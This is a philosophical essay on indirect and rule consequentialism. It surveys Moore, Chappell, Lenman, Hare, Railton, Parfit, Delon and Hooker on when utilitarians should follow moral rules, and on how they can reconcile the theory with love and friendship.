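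However, predictability comes from a settled practice, and one breach rarely harms it much. If the builder breaks one promise for an excellent reason and hardly anyone hears of it, people will trust her about as much as before. So her reason to become a person who keeps promises is stronger than her reason to keep this one. People can also follow bad rules predictably. Moore noted that in a society where certain kinds of theft are normal, one person may do little good by refusing to steal.

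### Moore's argument for never breaking a useful rule

Moore accepted that no moral rule is best in every case. We cannot prove even that murder always does more harm than the alternative, so some breaches of useful rules probably do good. But he argued that people should never assume that their own case is one of these, because "we can never know which those cases are". If keeping a rule does good in a large majority of cases, breaking it in any particular case is probably wrong. The individual can set against that probability only very uncertain estimates of the effects and their value. The question of breaking a rule also tends to arise because we strongly want something that we would get by breaking it.

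Moore's second argument applies even when someone can clearly see that breaking a rule would do good. Like Sidgwick, he feared that the breach would set a bad example and weaken the agent's own habits. People who hear about it will notice that it resembles ordinary wrongdoing and miss the circumstances that justified it. Moore even thought it right to punish someone for a justified breach that set no harmful example, because leaving it unpunished would encourage others to break the rule without justification.

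Moore restricted this advice to rules that are both generally useful and generally practised. He had in mind the bans on murder and theft, and the rules requiring hard work, temperance and promise-keeping, which he thought every known society needs, regardless of what it considers good in itself. He was less sure about chastity, because its usual defence assumes that people feel jealousy and fatherly affection, and he could imagine a civilised society without these feelings. He also denied that a person has a reason to follow a new rule alone just because it would do good if everyone followed it.

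Where no useful and established rule applies, Moore told people to consider the effects directly. He expected that they would usually do best by pursuing good things for themselves and those close to them, since people are more likely to succeed at what they strongly want. So he gave a strict defence of promises and of the constraints against killing and stealing, but his case for the freedom to favour oneself and one's family depends on a much looser generalisation, which, like Sidgwick's similar premise, is false of the well-off donor.

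The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* entry describes this as a very conservative form of indirect consequentialism, because Moore would keep the rule even against apparently compelling evidence. It is hard to see how he can justify this. A rule's general usefulness settles what to do in a particular case only if we know nothing else that matters about the case. Most people with a headache do not have meningitis, but a doctor who also finds a stiff neck and a rash should not send the patient home because of that statistic. Likewise, if I have promised to return a library book today and pass an injured cyclist on the way, I know much more about my situation than that promises are usually worth keeping.

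Moore's argument also depends only on how often breaking a rule would be wrong, not on how much is at stake. When a smoke alarm goes off, the cause is usually burnt toast, but it still makes sense to check the kitchen. Later in the chapter, Moore says that we should weigh the size of a good as well as the chance of getting it. By that standard, breaking a rule could be worth it if doing so would probably cause slight harm but had a small chance of saving many lives.

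Bias can also favour following the rule. The parent who is thinking of sending her daughter's school fees to a charity badly wants to pay them. If her wishes distort her judgment, they are more likely to make her overrate the case for paying.

Smart thought that Moore exaggerated both the usefulness of rules and our tendency to unconscious bias. But he considered Moore's position rational, unlike "rule worship", his name for keeping a rule when we know that breaking it would do more good. Neither Smart nor Moore offered evidence about how biased people are. They disagreed largely about how often people are wrong when they think they have found an exception.

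### How much a favourable estimate is worth

Richard Chappell has developed what seems to be the best part of Moore's argument. Suppose a rough calculation favours breaking a rule against harming people. A naive utilitarian takes the result as the act's expected value (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is). Chappell replies that people who believe they are the rare exception are mostly mistaken. The true expected value has to take that into account, and it may well be negative. A utilitarian who distrusts such calculations is still trying to do the most good, just as an archer who allows for the wind is still trying to hit the target. This utilitarian does not need a separate theory that makes rules the standard of right action.

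Suppose someone is tempted to break a rule on 1,000 occasions, and breaking it would do good on 10 of them. The person correctly spots 90% of these, which is 9, but also wrongly approves 10% of the other 990, which is 99. Of the 108 violations the person approves, only 9, or about 8%, would do good.

Suppose that a beneficial violation does 10 units of good and any other violation does 5 units of harm, compared with keeping the rule. The expected value of an approved violation is (1/12 × 10) − (11/12 × 5), which is −3.75. The agent judges violations of either kind correctly 90% of the time, and their approval makes it about eight times as likely that the violation would do good. But harmful violations are so much more common to begin with that this approval is still too weak a reason to break the rule.

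The result depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below makes one change to the original example.

| Change | Chance that an approved violation does good | Expected value of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | −3.75 |
| The gain is 55 instead of 10 | 8% | 0 |
| The agent wrongly approves 0.1% of harmful violations, not 10% | 90% | +8.5 |
| 10% of tempting violations do good, not 1% | 50% | +2.5 |
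| A second, independent judge with the same error rates also approves | 45% | +1.75 |

With the original error rates, the gain has to be eleven times the loss before breaking the rule is worth considering. High stakes alone are not enough, since a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 500 give an expected value of −375. Biased agents are also likely to overestimate the gain. A second opinion helps a great deal, but only if it is independent. If two business partners would both profit from a fraud, they probably share the same bias, so the second partner's opinion adds little.

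Chappell thinks that violating people's rights is practically guaranteed to have negative expected value. That may be true of most violations that people contemplate, but it depends on error rates that nobody has measured and that surely vary between people and kinds of decision. The argument therefore supports a presumption in favour of useful rules, which good enough evidence can defeat.

Moore could reply that overconfident people also believe their evidence is good enough. A swindler may sincerely think that he approves only one in a thousand harmful violations. In the original example, an agent who refused to break the rule on all 1,000 occasions would miss gains of 90 but avoid losses of 495. So people who cannot check their own record may do better to treat some rules as absolute, because they would talk themselves out of following a rule they treated only as a presumption.

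The presumption in favor of following a rule is strongest for someone who would gain from breaking it, is acting alone, and cannot test their estimate of the consequences. It is weaker for a hospital ethics committee deciding whether to breach a patient's confidence to warn someone in danger. The members have little to gain personally, can question one another, and can look up how earlier cases turned out.

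The argument also covers the case of the surgeon with five dying patients fairly well. Killing a sixth patient for organs saves a net four lives if the transplants work and the killing stays secret, but loses at least one if the transplants fail. With the invented error rates, the expected result is a loss of more than half a life, even before we count the patients who would be afraid to go to hospital. The original case stipulates that no such errors occur, but a real surgeon who felt certain of success would have good reason to distrust that feeling.

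The argument is much weaker for the parent with the school fees. She can rely on other people's studies of what the charity achieves instead of her own guesswork, and sending the money is against her own wishes. More than a small fraction of such gifts may also do more good than the fees. The presumption does not apply to the donor without dependants, who breaks no rule by giving.

### Effects nobody can foresee

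Unlike the errors discussed so far, the problem James Lenman raised in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) concerns effects that no one could ever observe. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, adapts one of Lenman's examples, in which a doctor many centuries ago saves the life of a pregnant woman who is an ancestor of Hitler. Ordinary acts can also have effects on this scale. If I drive to work, I delay other drivers by a few seconds. Eventually this changes when some couple conceives, so a different sperm fertilises the egg and they have a different child. That child then affects the timing of other conceptions. Over thousands of years, my drive may help to bring some tyrants into existence and prevent others, and I have no idea how the effects will balance out.

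Lenman concluded that if consequences determine what we ought to do, we have no idea what we ought to do. MIT's lecture notes, *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, apply this to the Holocaust, which had an enormous effect on who was born later. If the rightness of an act depends on all its actual consequences, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, though we obviously can.

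A century earlier, Moore had admitted that nobody had ruled out distant effects outweighing near ones. He suggested that distant effects might become trivial with time, so that whatever we do now will be "all the same a hundred years hence". Lenman's point about conception suggests that these effects grow instead.

Our ignorance of the very long run does not favour rules over calculation. A rule against lying can correct a liar's estimate of a lie's effects because people have seen what lying does to friendships and businesses, but nobody has seen what such a rule does over ten thousand years. The MIT notes mention the worry that consequentialism cannot even help us choose a decision procedure. If that is right, we have no more reason to think that ordinary rules are best in the very long run than to think that any individual act is.

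The standard reply is to judge acts by their expected value instead of their actual results. I have no more reason to think that saving a child will cause a massacre in the year 5000 than that it will prevent one. If I treat the two as equally likely, they cancel out, and the good of saving the child remains. Lenman objected that this depends on a controversial principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when we have no evidence either way. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that we cannot defend the principle independently, but argues that without it we would have to give up practical rationality altogether. Dorsey's *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012) argues that cluelessness should be no more of a problem for consequentialism than scepticism about knowledge is for belief in a real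 world.

Lenman also thought that the good we can foresee gives a consequentialist only a very weak reason to act, because it is tiny compared with the effects we cannot foresee. Chappell replies that the strength of the reason depends on how large the foreseeable good is in itself. This seems right, since a child's life does not become less valuable when other lives are also at stake.

These replies work better for single acts than for whole moralities. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves accepts reasoning from indifference in simple cases, where the unforeseeable effects are random. In complex cases, we have some reason to expect both lasting good and lasting harm, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, preventing deaths from malaria may lead to a permanently larger population, which could be good or bad.

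Keeping a promise to a friend looks like a simple case. A morality shared by millions of people looks more complex, because its rules about family and property affect how many children people have, what those children inherit and how quickly a society uses up its resources. We have reasons to think some of these long-run effects are good and others bad, so cluelessness may be a more serious problem for the best-available claim than for the decision to keep one promise. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. If so, cluelessness may also be a serious problem for the decision to keep one promise.

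Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) uses statistical theory to argue that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that we should adopt strategies based on them. An invented example shows how a pattern could be reliable when single acts are not. Suppose each kept promise does 1 unit of visible good, and its unforeseeable effects add or subtract 1,000 units, with an even chance of either. Whether keeping one promise does good overall is then almost entirely luck. Over a million promises, the visible good adds up to a million units while the good and bad luck largely cancel, so the total is positive about 84% of the time. Over four million promises, it is positive about 98% of the time.

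That calculation assumes that the unforeseeable effects are random and independent. If each act also shifts the future slightly in the same direction, as preventing malaria deaths might by increasing the population, then repeating the act multiplies that effect too. So statistics of this kind help with simple cluelessness but not with complex cluelessness, which whole moralities seem to raise.

For complex cases, Chappell recommends keeping to the reasons we can see until someone has a better estimate. One alternative is to replace each probability with a wide range of reasonable ones. Chappell worries that we might then have as much reason to support a "For Malaria Foundation" as the real Against Malaria Foundation. This worry is a good reason to keep preventing malaria, but it does not show that the visible benefits are a reliable guide to the total effect. In complex cases we can see some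 of the long-run considerations, and they conflict.

The MIT notes also discuss a narrower, everyday idea of consequences, in which a chain of causes often ends where somebody else makes a voluntary choice. Hitler's crimes would then not count as consequences of the doctor's act. Utilitarians who defend ordinary rules can hardly use this reply, because bad precedents and lost trust also cause harm through other people's voluntary choices.

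A bolder response is to deny that a moral theory must always be able to guide us. Chappell imagines a lever that will save the world if pulled one way and doom it if pulled the other, when I cannot find out which is which. The fate of the world still matters, even though I cannot use morality to decide which way to pull. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post with the same title as Lenman's paper, Chappell adds that we have to settle what matters before we ask whether we can reliably track it. The problem also affects every theory that gives consequences some weight, including most people's ordinary morality.

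This may save utilitarianism as a criterion of rightness, but it does not help utilitarians justify ordinary rules, which requires knowing what the rules achieve. Someone who thinks promises are binding in themselves has a reason to keep a promise whatever its effects in the distant future. Utilitarians can point to the generations of experience that Mill described and reasonably say that promise-keeping does more good than harm over the periods people have been able to observe. But if they say it is best in the long run, they are assuming that the rest of the future will not reverse the balance.

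## Accepting utilitarianism while acting on ordinary principles and attachments

A utilitarian who thinks that people do more good by following rules than by calculating still has to keep both the rules and the theory in mind. R. M. Hare gave the best-known account of how to do this in *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism* (1976) and the book *Moral Thinking* (1981). His account is mainly about principles, such as those against lying and killing. Later philosophers asked whether a similar account could work for love and friendship, which are harder to combine with a theory that counts everyone equally.

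### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

Hare distinguished an intuitive level of moral thinking from a critical level. At the intuitive level, we apply fairly simple principles, which most of us learned as children and feel strongly about. At the critical level, we take plenty of time and use as much information as we can get to work out what would be best in a particular case or which principles people should learn. Hare thought critical thinking uses the act utilitarian criterion and usually supports intuitive thinking as a decision procedure.

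Hare derived the utilitarian part from the meaning of moral words. If I judge that I ought to do something, he argued, I must accept the same judgment about every exactly similar situation, including those in which I am one of the other people affected. So I have to imagine being in each person's position, with that person's desires instead of my own. If I do this properly, I will give equal weight to everyone's equally strong desires and choose whatever satisfies them best overall. This is a strong conclusion to draw from the meaning of "ought", but his two levels of moral thinking don't depend on the argument. Hare thought that a follower of Kant could use them too.

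In his lecture *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) imagined two extreme characters. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, so he sees at once which act is best and needs no principles or good habits. The prole, named after the lower class in Orwell's *1984*, cannot think critically at all and has to pick up principles from other people. All of us are a bit of both, to different degrees and at different times. On Hare's view, the right act is the one the archangel would choose, and good intuitive principles help us get close to it.

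To explain how to choose these principles, Hare imagined an archangel bringing up ordinary children. The archangel would give them principles that they could not break without great repugnance. He would not teach them to calculate on every occasion, because he knows how often they would get it wrong. The principles must be simple enough to learn and broad enough to cover many situations that differ in detail. Hare compared a person without such principles to a driver who has to decide at each moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

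When two principles compete, the archangel considers when each would lead people to act well or badly, and weights each case by how likely it is to come up in the children's lives. Suppose he could teach them either to keep their promises or to keep them unless breaking them would do more good. The archangel could apply the exception perfectly. But if ordinary people who learned it broke ten promises wrongly for each one they broke rightly, he would leave it out, unless a justified breach typically did far more good than a wrong one did harm.

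Hare refused to call these principles rules of thumb. A navigator can depart from a rule of thumb without feeling bad, but a well-brought-up person who breaks a promise feels bad even when breaking it is right. Hare imagined smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in a trunk and lying to the border guards about its contents. He would be quite sure that he ought to lie, but he would still feel guilty, and he thought he would be a morally worse man if he didn't. A utilitarian should want him to have this feeling, because it will also hold him back when he is tempted to lie for his own convenience.

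The archangel also teaches the children to think critically as far as they can. They will need to when two principles conflict, as when a parent has promised a family picnic on the river and an old friend from Australia turns up with only that afternoon to see Oxford. They will also need to when, occasionally, a case is so unusual that they wonder whether their principles fit it at all. Most importantly, they will need critical thinking to revise the principles as the world changes and to choose which ones to pass on.

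Hare did not think philosophy could settle how readily a person should move to the critical level, because this depends on how well the person can think in the circumstances. Some people apply their principles too rigidly, but Hare suspected that more people, including himself, are too ready to set them aside. Someone who is good at deceiving himself may also deceive himself about whether he is fit to reason at the critical level. Hare's only protection against this is the repugnance that a good upbringing attaches to breaking a principle, and the people who most need that protection will feel the repugnance least.

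Hare also distinguished between right, rational and good acts. An act is right if the archangel would choose it, rational if it is the act most likely to be right given what the agent knows, and good if a good person would do it. Usually the same act is all three. But a man who could work out that he ought, on one occasion, to let down his closest friend may be unable to bring himself to do it. Hare called his loyalty good, though neither right nor rational. He thought educators should accept such cases, because people taught to make the exception would also let down their friends on many occasions when they shouldn't.

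### Deathbed promises and far-fetched cases

Hare disagreed with Smart about promises to the dying. Smart thought the survivor in the desert island example had a good utilitarian case for breaking his secret promise. Hare held that frustrating a person's desire harms them even if they never find out, and even if they are dead. He asked whether he would be willing for people to promise him on his deathbed that they would, for example, look after his children, and then give that promise no weight. He was not, and he concluded that breaking such promises is wrong by the act utilitarian calculation itself.

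This gives a secret promise some weight of its own, apart from the survivor's habits and other people's trust. But in Hare's example, the children also suffer if the friend breaks his word. On the desert island, a dead man's wish to help a jockey club competes with many patients' desires to get well. If all these desires count equally, the patients' desires will usually outweigh his. To reach the ordinary verdict, Hare would have to say that the survivor should stay at the intuitive level and keep the promise as a matter of principle. That is reasonable advice for someone whose reasoning nobody else can check, but by following it the survivor may still do less good than he could.

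Hare discussed a sheriff who can do the most good by hanging an innocent man, and who somehow knows that nobody will ever discover the man's innocence. Hare thought that such cases prove nothing against utilitarianism. In his view, our intuitions are sound because they give acceptable results in common cases, so it isn't surprising that killing an innocent person still seems wrong in an uncommon case, invented by a philosopher, where it does good. *Indirect Utilitarianism* applies this argument to the surgeon. Utilitarians should want people to be reluctant to take organs from an innocent passer-by.

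Hare compared critics who rely on far-fetched cases to people who reject seat belts because a belt occasionally does harm, for instance by keeping an unconscious driver in a burning car. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational to wear one. Someone choosing a moral principle should likewise consider both how common the bad cases are and how bad they are.

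This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the ban on killing patients because it would give a bad result in one invented hospital. But most critics who raise the surgeon's case are asking whether this particular killing would be right, not what surgeons should be taught. A driver who always wears a seat belt can admit that he would be better off without it in the burning car. Similarly, Hare has to admit that the archangel would operate, and he seems to have been willing to. In Williams's example, a visitor to a South American town can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth. Hare thought that decent people would accept the utilitarian answer, that the visitor should shoot, only "with the greatest repugnance", and that a utilitarian could readily agree.

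Hare therefore explains why the surgeon's killing seems wrong in a way that allows that it might not be wrong. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the intuition is mistaken. Someone who thinks that the sixth patient has a right not to be killed can agree that it is very useful for surgeons to believe this.

Hare's reply also covers only rare cases. Well-off parents can often choose between an advantage for their own children and a stranger's life, so Hare can't dismiss the school fees case as one our intuitions were never meant for. By his own method, a critical thinker should give such cases a lot of weight, and might decide to teach parents a principle that limits how much they spend on their own children.

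### Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

In a passage that appears in the British Academy memoir *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare observes that mutual love and affection "cannot be had without the right dispositions". The difficulty is having these dispositions towards someone while believing that she counts morally for no more than anyone else.

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) describes a husband, John, who takes wonderful care of his wife, Anne. When a friend remarks on it, John explains that people should help each other when they are specially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does. He also mentions his affection for her, but mainly as something that makes the work pleasant. Anne might have hoped that he did it at least partly for her sake. Railton says that John is alienated from his own affections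 because he looks at them from an impersonal point of view. Non-utilitarians can have this problem too. Railton also describes Helen, who has supported her friend Lisa through a depression and says that Lisa deserved it after all she had done for Helen, an explanation Lisa could find chilling.

Railton's solution starts with a tennis player who is so keen to win that he plays badly. A professional advises him to think less about winning and more about the game. He learns to enjoy the play for its own sake, and his results improve. He still wants to win and doesn't hide this from himself, and he would have given up the new approach if it had made him play worse. Railton thinks a person who wants to be happy can approach friendship in the same way. Someone who values his friends only as a source of happiness will not get much happiness from them, so he has a reason to start caring about them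 for their own sake. Railton calls a person who does this a sophisticated hedonist, because he aims at the happiest life he can have without always thinking about his happiness when he acts.

Similarly, a sophisticated consequentialist aims to live in the way that does the most good, but does not always decide what to do by asking what would do the most good. Railton's example is Juan, who is as attentive to his wife, Linda, as John is to Anne, but explains it differently: "I love Linda. I even like her." When his friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that nobody could have them if everyone kept asking who was in greatest need. He adds that people can't always put their families first, but that those who try to save the world without any private life tend to burn out.

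Juan acts from love, not in order to do the most good, but he would try to live differently if he came to think that his way of life was not morally defensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition. It concerns what Juan would do in other circumstances, so he need not think about it when he is choosing Linda's birthday present. Railton denies that such a condition makes a commitment less genuine. A woman can love both her husband and her child for their own sakes, although at most one of them can come first if their needs conflict. Most friendships would also end if the friends changed enough.

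Railton counts knowledge, autonomy, solidarity and beauty as good in themselves, along with happiness, so he is not strictly a utilitarian. A utilitarian could still take Juan's approach, but would have to justify Juan's love for Linda by what it adds to people's well-being, including the couple's.

Later in the article, Juan has a harder choice. He and Linda live in different cities and see each other every other week. One week she seems depressed, and he decides to make an extra trip. If he stayed home, he could send the fare to Oxfam to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Suppose this would do more good, even counting Linda's unhappiness and any harm to the marriage. Railton accepts that the trip is then wrong by the consequentialist criterion. But if Juan were the kind of husband who would send the money, he might love Linda less and do less good over his whole life. So it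 may be best for him to have a character that sometimes leads him to do the wrong thing.

### Clare and blameless wrongdoing

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a mother, Clare, who can either give her child some benefit or give a much greater benefit to an unfortunate stranger. She loves her child, so she chooses the child. As a consequentialist, Clare believes this is wrong. But she also believes it would be wrong to make herself stop loving her child, even if she could, because strong parental love does so much good. Parfit suggested that she can deny that she deserves blame, because she acts wrongly only from a motive that it would be wrong for her to lose. He called this blameless wrongdoing. *Indirect Utilitarianism* uses the same term for sticking to a good principle on the rare occasion when breaking it would be best.

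Clare's defence assumes that her love does more good than a weaker love would, even counting all the strangers she will fail to help because of it. It also assumes that she could not have helped the stranger while loving her child just as much. This second assumption is often false. Parents often refuse their children things to pay the mortgage or look after a grandparent, and love them no less. If a mother could send a term's school fees to a charity without loving her daughter any less, her love does not excuse her for keeping the money.

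The defence is much better in an emergency than in a slow decision such as choosing a school. If a loving mother sees her daughter and two strangers drowning, it is hard to imagine her not going to her daughter. But choosing a school takes months, and a parent who has read about the charity has plenty of time to act on what she has read.

### Whether one person can think at both levels

Hare wanted the same people to think at both levels. This avoids dividing society into an elite that knows the theory and a public that only follows the rules, which Williams attacked as "Government House" utilitarianism, but it raises a psychological problem. *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism* (Delon 2020) quotes Williams's two main statements of this problem. Williams argued that utilitarians thinking about honesty from the outside regard it as a device for producing good results, but an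 honest person doesn't experience it that way, and it won't produce those results if she does. He also said that our moral responses are "a way of seeing the situation", and that we cannot see it in this way and in the archangel's way at the same time. He allowed that people can return to their ordinary responses after reflecting as utilitarians, but objected that these responses would not be stable once people reflected on them.

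Hare answered that a commander in battle can think about tactics, victory, and the principles he learned in training at the same time. This doesn't seem to meet the objection, because the commander can value his tactics purely as a means to victory and they will work just as well. Williams was asking about someone who has to value honesty for itself while believing it is valuable only as a means.

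Dale Miller defends Hare by arguing that nobody needs to think in both ways at once. We can choose to take a detached view of someone who has wronged us, as if we were studying them, but we can't keep this up for long before our resentment returns. Ordinary moral feelings may be equally resilient. Gary Varner, who developed Hare's theory and applied it to animals, points to psychological research that distinguishes fast, emotional thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Delon finds this less reassuring, because the same researchers stress how unreliable fast thinking can be, and because critical thinkers did not design the intuitions that people actually have.

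Sanford Levy's *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism* (1994) also defends Hare, but denies that separating the two levels in time is enough. If a person is untroubled by a contradiction only because she never thinks of both halves together, that is "a sort of mystification". Levy instead discusses tastes, which seem a useful comparison. Suppose I stop taking sugar in my coffee to protect my teeth, and after a few months I prefer it without. I can remember why I acquired this preference and still enjoy the coffee for its own sake.

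The comparison has a limit, because my taste in coffee doesn't commit me to any belief about what other people should drink. If I believe that lying is wrong even when it does the most good, I can't consistently accept utilitarianism. But I can accept utilitarianism and still have a strong aversion to lying, and be glad that I have it. So Hare's theory seems coherent if the intuitive level consists of feelings, habits and firm intentions. It does not allow utilitarians to keep all the moral beliefs that usually go with those feelings and habits, and some people may find that their aversion to lying fades once they give up the belief.

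### Friendship with a condition attached

Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that Railton's solution fails for friendship because the kind of relationship two people have depends not only on their motives but partly on the conditions that govern it, including what would lead one of them to end it. Suppose a colleague has lunch with me every week, enjoys my company and never thinks about his career while we talk, but would drop me if I stopped being useful to his career. I would be naive to call him a friend. A sophisticated consequentialist seems to treat friends similarly, since he would drop them if they stopped being useful to the world.

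Elinor Mason replied in 1998 that a consequentialist need not put this condition on each friendship. Only the general disposition to form and keep friendships has to be justified by its results. A disposition to drop friends whenever they stopped being the best use of one's time would ruin every friendship, so it can hardly be the best disposition. A consequentialist with a better one will end friendships for much the same reasons as other people, such as betrayal. She would change her disposition only if being a good friend, in general, turned out to do less good than some other way of living.

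Mason's reply seems right, and I would not mind having a friend like that. But the less directly the condition applies to particular friendships, the less it does to make the consequentialist's actions right. If Juan asks only whether it is good to be a devoted husband, he will make many trips when the fare could have done more good elsewhere. He could avoid this by asking about every trip, but then he would be in the same position as John.

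In *A Morality Fit for Humans*, Pettit (2023) suggests how we can watch for wrong acts without constantly asking whether what we are doing is right. A guard can read a book beside a door if he is confident that he will hear anyone who tries to come in. Pettit says the guard has virtual control of the door because he is ready to act if he needs to. In the same way, I can help a friend move apartments simply because he is my friend, but if he asks me to help him move a body, the request prompts me to start thinking about whether it would be right.

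This works well for requests to help move a body, which are rare and hard to miss. But a utilitarian also has to watch for missed chances to do good, and for a well-off person almost every dinner with a friend is one, because the money could do more good elsewhere. A red light that goes on in all such cases will hardly ever be off. If it goes on only for things like concealing a killing, the utilitarian will live much as other people do and will often fail to do the most good.

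Pettit also thinks that acting out of friendship is good in itself, and that we can't give a friend this good by doing the same things out of general benevolence. This gives consequentialists an extra reason to act as friends do. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure can't appeal to this reason, and Pettit grants that the usual complaints about consequentialist psychology may succeed against that view.

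*The alienation objection* (Chappell 2023) considers another defence, on which concern for particular people is already part of a utilitarian's motivation. Someone who cares about everyone's well-being can care about Linda and each of the villagers as individuals, rather than as contributions to a total. That would be an improvement, but it gives Juan no reason to care more about Linda than about any of the villagers, and presumably she would like him to.

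### Respecting animals while regarding them as replaceable

Animal farming is a hard test for Hare's theory. Hare and Varner both defended some humane animal farming on the grounds that a short, happy life is better for an animal than no life, and that farmers would not breed these animals if nobody ate them. If a farmer painlessly kills an animal and replaces it with an equally happy one, no well-being is lost overall. At the intuitive level, however, Varner wants people to respect all sentient animals and not kill them unnecessarily. He likes the idea of raising bison on huge unfenced ranges on the Great Plains and killing them where they live, with as little pain and stress as possible. People would then have to respect individual bison while also regarding them as replaceable.

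Delon doubts that most people can do this, because eating animals affects how people think of them. In one experiment Delon cites, Loughnan and colleagues gave people either dried beef or dried nuts, and those who ate the beef attributed less of a mind and a lower moral status to cows. Bratanova and colleagues found that people thought tree kangaroos less sentient when they classed them as food. Most meat-eaters say it is wrong to harm sentient creatures, and one way to relieve the discomfort of eating them anyway is to decide that they don't matter much. Delon expects that teaching people they may eat an animal they are supposed to respect will lead them to respect it less.

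Varner himself thinks people should not see their pets as replaceable, since seeing them that way is incompatible with loving them. Delon asks why farm animals should be different. When a dog dies, its owners may get another, but they grieve for the first and don't think the new dog makes up for its death. A meat business, by contrast, depends on one animal being as good as another.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about two-level thinking, since the participants were not trying to follow Hare's theory. Delon accepts that some ranchers might both respect their bison and regard them as replaceable, but doubts that shoppers could, because they never meet the animals. That seems likely, since shoppers' respect for the animals would be weak, and the pleasure of eating bison would give them a reason to abandon that respect.

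Unlike Williams, Delon does not conclude that people should abandon two-level thinking, but he thinks it supports a different intuitive principle, to stop eating animals. A strict rule is also easier to keep than one that distinguishes between kinds of farm. Delon cites Rothgerber's finding that people who eat only ethically produced meat break their own rules more often than vegetarians do, and feel less guilty about it.

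There is no similar way to avoid the problem with people. Varner accepts that everyone is replaceable in explicitly utilitarian thinking, including the thinker's own children. Parents who believe this at the critical level have to put it aside at home. Most could probably do so easily, because a parent's love depends little on theory and is very hard to lose. Two-level thinking is more fragile when the feeling it relies on is weak or when losing that feeling would be convenient.

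### Prudent, sophisticated, self-effacing and rule utilitarians

Chappell distinguishes four views that people easily confuse, and the desert island promise shows how they differ. A prudent utilitarian aims to do the most good, and keeps the promise because he knows calculations in favour of breaking promises are unreliable. A sophisticated utilitarian accepts the same theory but has whatever motives he expects to be best, so he may keep the promise out of loyalty to his dead friend. A self-effacing utilitarian decided that believing in utilitarianism was doing harm, and managed to stop believing it. He now keeps the promise because he thinks promises are binding. A rule utilitarian keeps it because the best set of rules requires him to, even if breaking it would do more good.

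The self-effacing utilitarian no longer feels any conflict with ordinary morality, but only because he has given up the theory. The rule utilitarian has changed the criterion of rightness, while the prudent and sophisticated utilitarians remain act utilitarians. Prudence mainly reduces the conflict over what to do. A prudent surgeon leaves the sixth patient alone, and a prudent business partner doesn't commit fraud for charity. Prudence does less to reduce the conflict over motives, since a man who visits his sick friend because such visits reliably do good sounds a lot like John.

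The sophisticated utilitarian avoids most of the conflict over motives, because he acts from love and loyalty as other people do. But he may have to believe that some of his most loving acts are wrong. Most people would see nothing wrong with Juan's trip, for example, but he has to believe it is wrong if the fare would have done more good paying for a well.

Someone could be prudent about killing and lying and sophisticated about family and friends. She would then act and feel much like a decent person who had never heard of utilitarianism, but she would disagree about the reasons. She would think that the patient's claim not to be killed and Linda's being Juan's wife matter morally only because of the consequences of treating them as important. She would also find it hard to defend buying new shoes instead of saving a life, since she could give the money away without losing any friends.

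## Making the best rules the standard of right action

An act utilitarian who lives by good rules must still say that some of the acts those rules lead to are wrong. Rule consequentialism avoids this by holding that an act's wrongness depends on the rules that would be best for people to accept. The act that would do the most good can therefore be wrong in itself, not just risky to attempt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) suggests that the first rule consequentialist was George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that rules should serve the public good but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

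In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Brad Hooker (2020), rule consequentialism's best-known defender, imagines that your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, but nobody saw you, and the truth will annoy her and cause tension between you. An act utilitarian may advise you to be the kind of person who tells the truth here. But under act utilitarianism, your honest answer was still wrong if a lie would have had better results. Hooker finds it very odd to condemn an act that someone chose in the way the theory recommends. He grants that distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure makes this consistent, but the problem doesn't arise on his own view. There, the honest answer is right because the best rules require honesty when no disaster threatens.

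The two theories also differ over whose habits matter. An act utilitarian asks which rules it would be best for you in particular to live by, given how other people actually behave, and the answer may differ for your neighbour. Hooker asks which rules it would be best for nearly everyone to have.

### Hooker's formula

Hooker set out his version in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the formula. An act is wrong if and only if the code of rules with the highest expected value forbids it. A code's expected value is the well-being we would expect if "the overwhelming majority of everyone everywhere in each new generation" internalised it, with some priority for the worst off and taking into account all the costs of getting people to internalise it. If several codes tie for best, the one closest to conventional morality determines which acts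 are wrong.

Hooker takes the overwhelming majority to be 90%. If everyone accepted and kept the rules against assault and theft, rules about punishment would take effort to teach and do no good, so the best code for such a world would leave them out. According to Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable Versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, the figure should be high enough that the rules are still meant for everyone, but low enough to leave a serious problem with people who don't keep them. Hooker accepts that 90% is somewhat arbitrary.

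People internalise a rule when it shapes their motives and not just their beliefs, and this takes time and effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a simple code is worth *n* once people accept it, and a more complicated and demanding one is worth *n* + 5. If the burden of teaching is 1 for the simple code and 7 for the demanding one, their net values are *n* − 1 and *n* − 2, so the simple code is better. The burden recurs because each generation of infants starts out about as selfish as the last.

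Sidgwick wanted utilitarians to count the burden of moving people from their existing rules to better ones. Hooker counts only the burden of teaching children who have no moral code yet. Otherwise, a sexist society would have a reason to keep its sexist rules just because people there had grown up with them. Critics have asked who would do the teaching. If the teachers already live by the ideal code, someone has to explain how they learned it. If they don't, the conflict between their old morality and the new one is a burden that should be counted too.

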